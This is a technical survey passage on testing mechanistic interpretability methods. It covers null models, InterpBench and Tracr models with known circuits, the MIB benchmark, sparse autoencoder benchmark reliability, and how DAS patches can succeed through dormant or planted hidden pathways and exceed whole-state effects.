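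To test a claim about individual neurons, a researcher can rotate a layer's activations with a random orthogonal matrix, which mixes the neurons but preserves all distances and angles. If the rotated "neurons" are as easy to interpret as the originals, there is no evidence that the original neurons are special. The test doesn't require retraining the language model and can reuse stored activations. It is useless as a null model for linear probing, however, because an ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation and do just as well as before.

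## Trying the method on models whose mechanism is known

Researchers build a model around a chosen mechanism and check whether the attribution method recovers it. This tests whether the method finds mechanisms that are present, whereas a null model can show that it finds mechanisms that aren't there.

A published circuit is a poor substitute for a known mechanism, because nobody knows whether the circuit is right. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from another prompt. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP made the answer wrong 99.9% of the time, yet that MLP isn't in the reference circuit, because Wang and colleagues studied only the attention heads. A method that correctly identified the MLP would therefore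 be marked wrong.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to get a model with a known mechanism is to write its weights by hand. The Tracr compiler automates this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. In the model compiled from the program that calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x", an MLP marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks.

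The resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every feature has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often seem to pack many features into shared dimensions. A search method may do well on such a network just because the network has few working parts to choose from.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary transformers to use the mechanism of a compiled program. They assigned each component of the compiled model to a component of a new transformer, which also had unassigned heads. Each round of training takes two inputs, $b$ and $s$, and has three parts.

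1. Pick a step of the program and run both models on $b$, but with that step's value taken from $s$. Adjust the transformer so that its output matches the program's. If $b$ is "xxaa" and $s$ is "aaaa", patching the marks should change the last answer from 0.5 to 0.
2. Pick a component with no assigned step and patch it from $s$. Adjust the transformer so that it still gives the right answer for $b$.
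3. Run the transformer on $b$ without any patch and adjust it towards the right answer.

Each part has its own error term, and training tries to reduce all of them:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} + w_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} + w_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacked the strict term. Suppose a network is meant to compute $3x+2$ in a single node, $A$, but its output is $A + B - C$, where $A = 3x+2$ and $B = C = x$. The network gives the right answer on every input, and patching $A$ has exactly the predicted effect, because $B$ and $C$ cancel. But patching $B$ alone changes the output, so $B$ is part of how the network works despite being outside the intended circuit. The strict term penalises that change in output. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, networks trained without the term often had influential components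 outside the intended circuit.

InterpBench, the resulting collection, has 86 models. One performs a simplified version of IOI, and the others follow compiled programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam keywords. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main program models until they passed every patching test on validation data.

### How realistic the built models are

For the fraction-of-"x" task, Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weights in one MLP matrix. The KL divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. They also ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated everything it rejected, and recorded each model's accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary network's accuracy was 0.80 for the strictly trained models and 0.57 for the Tracr models. Training without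 the strict term gave slightly more realistic results, with a KL divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to interpret.

This is good evidence that the models are more realistic than Tracr's. But the ordinary networks in the comparison were also tiny and had learned only one task, so it isn't evidence that the built models resemble a language model.

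The known circuit also depends on the intervention. A component outside it can still add a constant to the output, which patching from another input preserves and zero ablation removes. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Ablating many components together can also change the output, because the main models' training patched only one outside component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the true circuit, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. In the fraction-of-"x" model, no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value. Even a circuit the experimenter built in can therefore fail a faithfulness test. For 69 models added later, training patched a random half of the outside components together, which also discourages backup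 components.

### Precision and recall of edges

When we know the true circuit, we can count a method's mistakes directly. Precision is the share of recovered edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of that circuit's edges that the method recovered. Suppose a model has 100 edges, 10 of them in the true circuit, and the method gives every edge a score.

| Score threshold | Edges kept | True edges kept | Precision | Recall |
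|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% |
| Low | 30 | 10 | 33% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold only adds edges, so recall can't fall. Precision usually falls, because lower-ranked edges are more often false. A paper that reports only precision or only recall at a single threshold can therefore make the same ranking look excellent or poor.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of false edges kept. It equals the chance that a random true edge scores higher than a random false one, so random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When true edges are rare, the AUROC can be high even if most of the edges a threshold keeps are false. For example, if a model has 10 true edges and 990 false ones, a threshold that keeps 9 true edges and 50 false ones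 has 90% recall and keeps 5% of the false edges, but its precision is 9/59, or 15%.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted missed and false edges on 16 InterpBench models. Missed edges made up 72% of the errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for CircuitLasso, the method the paper introduces. Each method's precision was therefore higher than its recall over the 16 models combined.

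The units being compared also have to match. InterpBench's training constrains whole attention heads, so it doesn't determine whether a head acts through its queries, keys or values. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a head as found if a method picked any of these parts.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models by AUROC. ACDC clearly beat both EAP ($p \approx 0.00006$) and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons on circuits found by people had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC also beat a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges ($p \approx 0.028$), but that result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs of methods. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not significant ($p \approx 0.10$). They conclude from this that EAP-IG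 is as good as ACDC, but 16 models are too few to establish that.

EAP's poor result may come partly from how the models were made. EAP relies on a single gradient, and these models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every test.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) mostly uses ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It also includes one model built to have a known mechanism, a small transformer trained to do IOI using the InterpBench method.

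The circuit localisation track scores methods by CPR and CMD, the two summaries of faithfulness across circuit sizes. It measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the results with straight lines. Half of the score therefore comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain the whole model gets a CMD of 0.75, almost the same as random circuits scored. A method whose circuits recover nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards gets 0.035, although researchers usually want to study the smaller circuits.

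The table shows CMD for three of the eleven combinations of model and task, along with AUROC on the built model. Lower CMD and higher AUROC are better. The table includes both the input and activation versions of EAP-IG.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 | CMD, IOI in Qwen | CMD, easier science questions in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
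| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The input version of EAP-IG did best overall on CMD and CPR, but on the known circuit it did no better than information flow routes, which compares what one component writes with what the next one reads, without making interventions. EAP with mean ablation did far worse than ordinary EAP on CMD for IOI in GPT-2 (0.29 against 0.03) but slightly better on the known circuit (0.78 against 0.73). The CMD tests replace activations with values from paired prompts, which favours methods that use the same kind of replacement to find circuits.

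These AUROC differences come from a single built model, and the random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small gaps mean little. They do show that a good CMD doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges. (Geng and colleagues' misranked pairs included InterpBench circuits too.)

The result for exact patching is odd, because exact patching measures the effects that the other methods estimate. *MIB* suggests that some of the poor results may be due to the small number of examples, which was limited by the amount of computation exact patching needs. It also suggests that the effects of changing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. But an AUROC of 0.28 is well below chance, and reversing the ranking would give 0.72. That could happen if many true edges had large negative scores, so it would be worth checking the signs before concluding that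 the method is at fault.

Later entries improved the scores on ordinary models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report gains from averaging several methods' scores and from dropping edges whose effects change sign between data samples. For IOI in GPT-2, the best average had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG (inputs), but its CMD stayed at 0.03. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which introduced that average, reports the best overall leaderboard performance, but covers only three of the eleven combinations. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP, another gradient-based method, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and second best on the other two. None of the shared-task entries has a score on the known circuit,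 so we can't tell whether they find true edges more reliably.

*MIB*'s other track, causal variable localisation, tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. For example, adding the ones digits in 17 + 25 produces a carry of 1. If we replace the model's stored carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should become 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

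DAS generally did best here, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. When the variable was a city's continent, the average scores across layers in Llama were 75% for DAS, 68% for selected neurons and 64% for autoencoder features. Arad and colleagues report that two non-linear extensions of DAS raised its score to 83–84%, but warn that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

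This track has no known answer, since nobody built a carry variable into Llama. On prompt pairs chosen so that only the carry differed, patching seemed to locate the variable in the middle layers. But in those pairs the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer, and the effect disappeared with random pairs. *MIB* concludes that the models may not have a carry variable. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong. Testing on a model built with a known mechanism removes this ambiguity.

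### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Known answers can also show whether a benchmark measures the right thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested popular measures of sparse autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Some features are much more common than others, and some can appear only when a "parent" feature does.

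Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 features each and added three deliberately damaged ones, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. He also built an oracle from the first 4,096 true features, which are generally the more common ones. He measured true quality by pairing learned directions with true ones and averaging their cosine similarities. The oracle scores 1 by construction, and the trained autoencoders scored between 0.56 and 0.79.

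A good benchmark should rank the autoencoders in roughly this order. Chanin could test three measures in this way:

- Sparse probing, this time with 16 features per concept, had a rank correlation with true quality of between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for one concept and checks whether related concepts survive. At its standard setting, which removes ten features, the correlation was −0.03.
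- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes features linked to a misleading cue and measures how much a biased classifier improves. Its correlation was 0.65 when it removed ten features, but −0.64 when it removed 500. Even at ten, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

Only sparse probing ranked the autoencoders reasonably well by true quality, and it had trouble ranking the best ones. On single features, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 99%, even though their true quality varied widely.

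A second test shuffled the decoder of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. This should ruin the autoencoder, because its features then write in the wrong directions. Sparse probing scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and the automated description score stayed at 0.790, because neither measure uses the decoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and a test of editing facts about cities fell from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP also fell, from 0.046 to 0.004, though its original score varied by about 0.03 between reruns. The damage lowered the less reliable SCR but not the measure that best tracked true quality, so testing a claim about how features affect the model requires a measure that uses the decoder.

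The rankings may not carry over completely to real models. When Chanin changed how often the artificial features appeared or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation among trained autoencoders ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variation had only five autoencoders.

### What success and failure justify

Built models are much easier to analyse than ordinary ones. In InterpBench's IOI model, patching a typical circuit component made the answer wrong 99% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the figure was 1.4% for a typical component of the published circuit and 0.8% for one outside it. If a method recovers the built circuit, its code works and it can find a mechanism that accounts for nearly all of the model's behaviour. This doesn't show that it can find a mechanism spread over many weak components with backups, in a model that performs thousands of other tasks.

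Gupta and colleagues argue that methods which fail on these simple models won't give faithful results on the largest language models. But tiny gradients could make EAP fail on a built model and not on an ordinary one. Before rejecting a method, a researcher should check the size of the gradients and whether the method uses the intervention and units for which the circuit is known. If the method still misses simple circuits in several built models, its results on similar claims about a language model need independent support from exact patching.

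Researchers can also easily tune a method to these tests, because the models and their true edges are public. *MIB* hides some test prompts, including new names and objects, but researchers can still tune a method to the same few models. A fairer test would choose the threshold and other settings on some programs, then measure precision and recall with those settings on programs that work differently. Testing for a particular weakness requires a model built for that purpose, such as one with a planted dormant pathway that only an intervention activates.

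Finding the right edges does not show what the components compute. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's components do and how they work together. The compiled programs are useful for this test because they specify what each component should do.

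## Detecting effects created by the intervention

A patch can produce the answer a hypothesis predicts through a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary prompts. The answer is the same either way, so the output alone can't show whether this has happened. The risk is greatest for methods that learn what to patch, because training rewards any change that produces the predicted answer.

### Patching one direction

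To test whether a network stores a particular variable, researchers often patch only part of an activation. Let $h_t$ be the activation on the prompt they are running, $h_s$ the activation on the prompt that supplies the new value, and $v$ a direction of length one. The patched activation is

$$h' = h_t + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_t)\,v$$

The number $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along $v$. The patch replaces that number with its value from the other prompt and leaves the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

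To find $v$ with DAS, the researcher first writes the proposed mechanism as a small program. For IOI, the program might record whether the repeated name came first or second and then output the name in the other position. Changing that record changes the program's answer, and the new answer becomes the training label. With the model's weights frozen, DAS adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until patching along $v$ makes the model give that label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p(\text{label})$. DAS can also learn several directions for one variable. Its standard score, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model gives the program's answer.

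### A dormant pathway in three neurons

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a tiny network in which such a patch succeeds for the wrong reason. The network multiplies its input $x$ by $(1, 0, 1)$, so its three hidden neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is the sum of these neurons weighted by $(0, 2, 1)$, which is $x$ again. The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero on every input.

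Suppose we patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the disconnected neuron with the dormant one and leaves out the neuron that does the work. If the network is running on the input 1 and we patch from the input 5, the hidden states are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. They differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patched state is

$$(1,0,1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (3,2,1)$$

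and the output is $0\cdot3 + 2\cdot2 + 1\cdot1 = 5$. The network behaves as if we had changed its stored input, but the third neuron still holds 1. The disconnected neuron supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch used that difference to switch on the dormant neuron. No input could have done this.

Real MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so its output matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity to zero. Makelov and colleagues therefore split a learned direction into the part that the matrix maps to zero and the part orthogonal to it, and patch along the second part alone. Most of the effect should disappear if it depended on a dormant pathway.

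They ran this test on IOI, using DAS to learn a direction for the position of the repeated name, first in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and then in the residual stream just after that layer. Both places lie between the S-Inhibition Heads, which write the position signal, and the Name Mover Heads, which read it. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference. A drop above 100% means that the model on average gives the wrong name a higher logit, which is the aim of the patch.

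| Location | Learned direction | Part that later components read | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the middle column covers the part that the three main Name Mover Heads read when they decide where to attend.

Patching the whole MLP activation, which transfers every natural difference between the two prompts, slightly strengthened the original answer. The learned direction therefore produced an effect that the MLP doesn't normally have. But in the residual stream, the effect persisted in both comparisons. The learned direction there also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

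Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, since the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so an effect of this kind doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test would also reject correct directions. In the three-neuron network, the correct direction is $(0,0,1)$, the neuron that carries the input. Its component along the output weights is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that component alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the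 correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

This result depends on a scaling choice. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length one. With this rescaling, patching along the remaining part of the correct direction gives an output of 5, so the correct direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expected it to fail by more. The illusory direction also passes, because the output weights read only one line through the space of hidden states and the remaining parts of both directions lie along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The test is therefore useless in the toy network, but this doesn't settle whether it works in GPT-2 small, where the output matrix reads 768 dimensions.

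Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that natural activations will often vary in directions the next layer ignores, so a correct direction can easily have a component that the next layer ignores. Rotating the toy network's hidden state can also make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but reply that the same rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

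The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. The MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of only 4.2%, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same task, and three effects of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues object that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can reflect a very small change in probability. For example, the logit difference halves if the right answer's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%.

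The warning about near-ties is fair, but the average IOI prompt starts with a logit difference of about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is about 1.6 logits. Interchange accuracy can also miss components that matter. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, DAS scored 0% on every layer 8 attention head taken alone, including the two that send the position signal according to the published circuit.

Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. There, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer. DAS must be trained on many pairs and tested on separate ones before its result is evidence of how a model recalls facts.

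Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the effect. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure, because the network can respond this way. But researchers using DAS usually want to know whether a component carries a signal on ordinary prompts, and the MLP result gives no reason to think that the layer 8 MLP carries the position signal on those prompts.

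### Harmless and harmful departures

Many kinds of patch create activations that no natural prompt produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$, we get $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The paper also measures departures from natural activations for DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of prompt.

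A departure is harmless to many claims if the later layers respond as they would have without it. The simplest case is added activity that the next weight matrix maps to zero. A departure is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer after the patch.

In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, the same patch produces both outcomes. A small network has four inputs and three units, and it outputs A if any unit is active. Natural A inputs activate only unit 1 or unit 2, and natural B inputs activate no units. Unit 3, which no natural input activates, computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs zero if the result is negative.

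The average difference between A and B inputs is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the B input $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. Unit 3 then computes $0.5+0.5-1+0.5 = 0.5$, while units 1 and 2 remain inactive. The network outputs A, as the hypothesis predicts, but only through unit 3, which natural A inputs never activate. Adding the same difference to the other B input, $(0,0,1,1)$, activates unit 1, which natural A inputs also activate.

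A hidden pathway can also leave the answer unchanged on the tested prompts but change it on others, such as those using a different sentence template. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. At a signal strength of 0.9, the patched network outputs C, although a signal that weak would never produce C naturally.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. The pathway may not matter if the claim is only that a direction can control the answer, but showing that the model normally uses the direction requires ruling out hidden pathways.

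Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls the patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small amount of this term brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. They warn that a smaller departure from natural activations can still activate a hidden pathway, and they don't offer a general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

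### Testing detectors on planted pathways

The obvious way to detect these effects is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, an interpretability library for reward models, labels a patch pernicious if it lies far from natural activations and has a large effect. But nobody can check these labels in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway.

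In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks. In the subject–verb agreement task, "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". In the gender task, "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he", not "she".

Each planted unit sits a few layers after the patch and computes

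$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to an MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. A patch that pushes $u \cdot x$ past the threshold switches it on.

Switching the planted units off then shows which patches depended on them. A successful patch counts as a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the predicted answer with the units on and the opposite answer with them off. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, patch location and pathway type.

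The planted units acted in four ways. Some wrote directly to the output, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread their drive over 64 neurons. These three types all pushed at least one unit outside its natural range. The fourth and hardest type spread its drive over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

Distance from natural activations poorly separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activation and a related local measure had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 across the four models, worse than guessing. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking intervention can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance, the measure in Nadaf's library,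 had AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82.

### Clamping what happens after the patch

Liu and Chen's alternative looks at the layers after the patch. For each answer, they first record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that produce it, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then repeat the patched run, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for the answer the patch produced. If most of the preference for that answer disappears, the patch was relying on unnatural activity. They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution:

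$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

$LD$ is the logit difference after the patch, and $LD_{\text{clamped}}$ is its value when the later neurons must stay in range. Suppose a typical natural prompt has a logit difference of 4, the patch gives 3, and clamping lowers that to −1. HPC is then $(3+1)/4 = 1$, so out-of-range activity added as much logit difference as a typical natural prompt has. If clamping lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 2.8, HPC is 0.05. Activity that does not affect later layers has no effect on the score.

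HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model and task when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed in range. The table gives the AUROC for the gender task. For the last column, Liu and Chen first moved the later activations towards the 30 most similar natural ones, which can also remove unusual combinations.

| Model | Distance to nearest natural activation, all types | HPC, some unit out of range | HPC, every unit in range | HPC with natural combinations, every unit in range |
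|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The high scores partly reflect how Liu and Chen built the benchmark. For planted units that write directly to the output, clamping is almost the same as switching the units off, which is how Liu and Chen assigned the correct labels. They call these cases sanity checks and treat the in-range pathways as the real test.

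The benchmark also confirmed that DAS can exploit hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with out-of-range pathways present, 81–100% of its successes drew most of their margin from the planted units. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, but reached 76% in Qwen. On the gender task in GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural downstream activity during training cut the share from nearly all successes to under 5%. DAS still succeeded on 87–89% of patches, down from 94–98%, so a direction that worked through the model's own mechanism was available, but training without the penalty had found one that relied on the planted units.

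### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then ran HPC on the same models without planted units, counting a success as suspicious if HPC was above 1. In GPT-2 and both Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes for standard patches and ordinary DAS were suspicious.

They also tried to provoke the problem by training DAS while blocking either the direction it had already found or the main directions in which natural activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of those main directions blocked, DAS still produced 2,232 successes across three tasks, including IOI, and none was suspicious. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the blocked directions.

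Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction blocked, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement (32%) and 10 of 71 on the gender task (14%) had an HPC above 1. All of these cases came from patches at the final token, and none were on IOI. These successes may have come from the wrong mechanism, but nobody has confirmed this, because without planted units there is no known right answer to compare them with. Clamping can also trigger compensation in later layers, which makes HPC less accurate.

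The low rates don't rule out hidden pathways in general. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when some unit left its natural range, but at most 2.6% when none did. HPC clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, so it can also miss a pathway that runs through attention or earlier tokens.

### Why a learned part can exceed the whole

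Patching a subspace found by DAS often produces a larger effect than patching the entire activation that contains it, as it did in the residual stream in Makelov and colleagues' experiment. One possible explanation is that DAS has isolated the variable and left out interference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) tests this explanation using whole-state patching as a reference. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself produces from the natural difference between two prompts.

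Their explanation uses the same approximation as attribution patching, the gradient multiplied by the change in the activation. Suppose the gradient is $(1,-1)$ and the activations on two prompts differ by $(2,1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of

$$(1\times2) + (-1\times1) = 1$$

Patching only the first axis has an effect of 2, and patching only the remaining axis has an effect of −1. Under this approximation, the effects of parts at right angles always add up to the effect of the whole, so patching both axes has an effect of 1. Patching the first axis alone has a larger effect because it leaves out the negative effect of the other axis.

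Training can go further by choosing a direction between the gradient and the change. For a gradient $w$ and a change $\Delta$, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

In this example, that is $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt2\sqrt5) \approx 2.08$.

The extra effect can come from moving the activation along an axis where the prompts don't differ, even when there is no interference to remove. Suppose the prompts differ by $(1,0)$ and the gradient is $(1,1)$. Patching the first axis, which contains the entire natural change, has an effect of 1. Patching a direction halfway between the change and the gradient has an effect of 1.21, because it also moves the activation by 0.35 along the second axis. If the gradient is $(0,1)$ instead, patching the whole state has no effect, while patching the halfway direction has an effect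 of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues' construction has this form, with a disconnected first axis and a dormant second one.

### Changing only the training objective

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, until the model is almost certain of the new answer, so training DAS with this loss can favor directions that exceed the whole-state effect. To test whether the objective causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same starting directions with different losses. They used 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and tasks that included grammar, sentiment, facts about cities, and IOI.

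They began with the output of the last layer at the final token. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as switching the whole prompt, so that effect is the correct reference. DAS with a cross-entropy loss exceeded it in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.6 and 3 times the reference, depending on the model. With a squared-error loss that targeted the reference, the median distance from it was only 3%.

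A second feature that changes along with the intended one could also make the whole-state effect smaller. For instance, some number-agreement pairs change both the noun and its number (singular or plural). Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that changed only the number, and DAS exceeded the reference in all 84 combinations of model and task.

In six smaller models, they measured the whole-state effect for each part of a sentence at each layer. The DAS effect with cross-entropy was significantly larger than the whole-state effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. The influence of the objective was clearest with squared error. The DAS effect also tended to exceed the location's whole-state effect when the target was the effect of switching the whole prompt, but the excess mostly disappeared when the target was the location's own whole-state effect.

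Training unsurprisingly reached its target, but this doesn't prove that the new direction encodes the right variable. The size of a DAS effect depends so heavily on the training objective that a larger effect is not, by itself, better evidence.

Much of the excess inside the models came from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held every later attention weight at its value from the unpatched run, the excess fell by 58%, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. Patching along a learned direction can make later heads attend much more to the patched token than they would after a natural change.

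### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for reporting any learned effect. The first is to measure the whole-state effect at the same location, with a confidence interval. Because a location may matter only in combination with another, the researcher patches it both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, then uses whichever contribution is larger on the training pairs.

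The researcher then reports the effect of patching the learned direction divided by the effect of patching the whole state. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, the excess is not extra evidence about the location. If patching the learned direction has an effect where whole-state patching has none, the result is not evidence that the model uses that location. In every case, the researcher repeats the learned patch with the later attention weights frozen.

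The table shows the results of applying these steps to Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film review containing "this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Effects are scaled so that 1 is the effect of switching the whole review.

| Patched location | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | No excess |
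| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | Large excess, mostly through attention |
| Last layer, final token | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 | Large excess, not through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | No evidence that the model uses this location |

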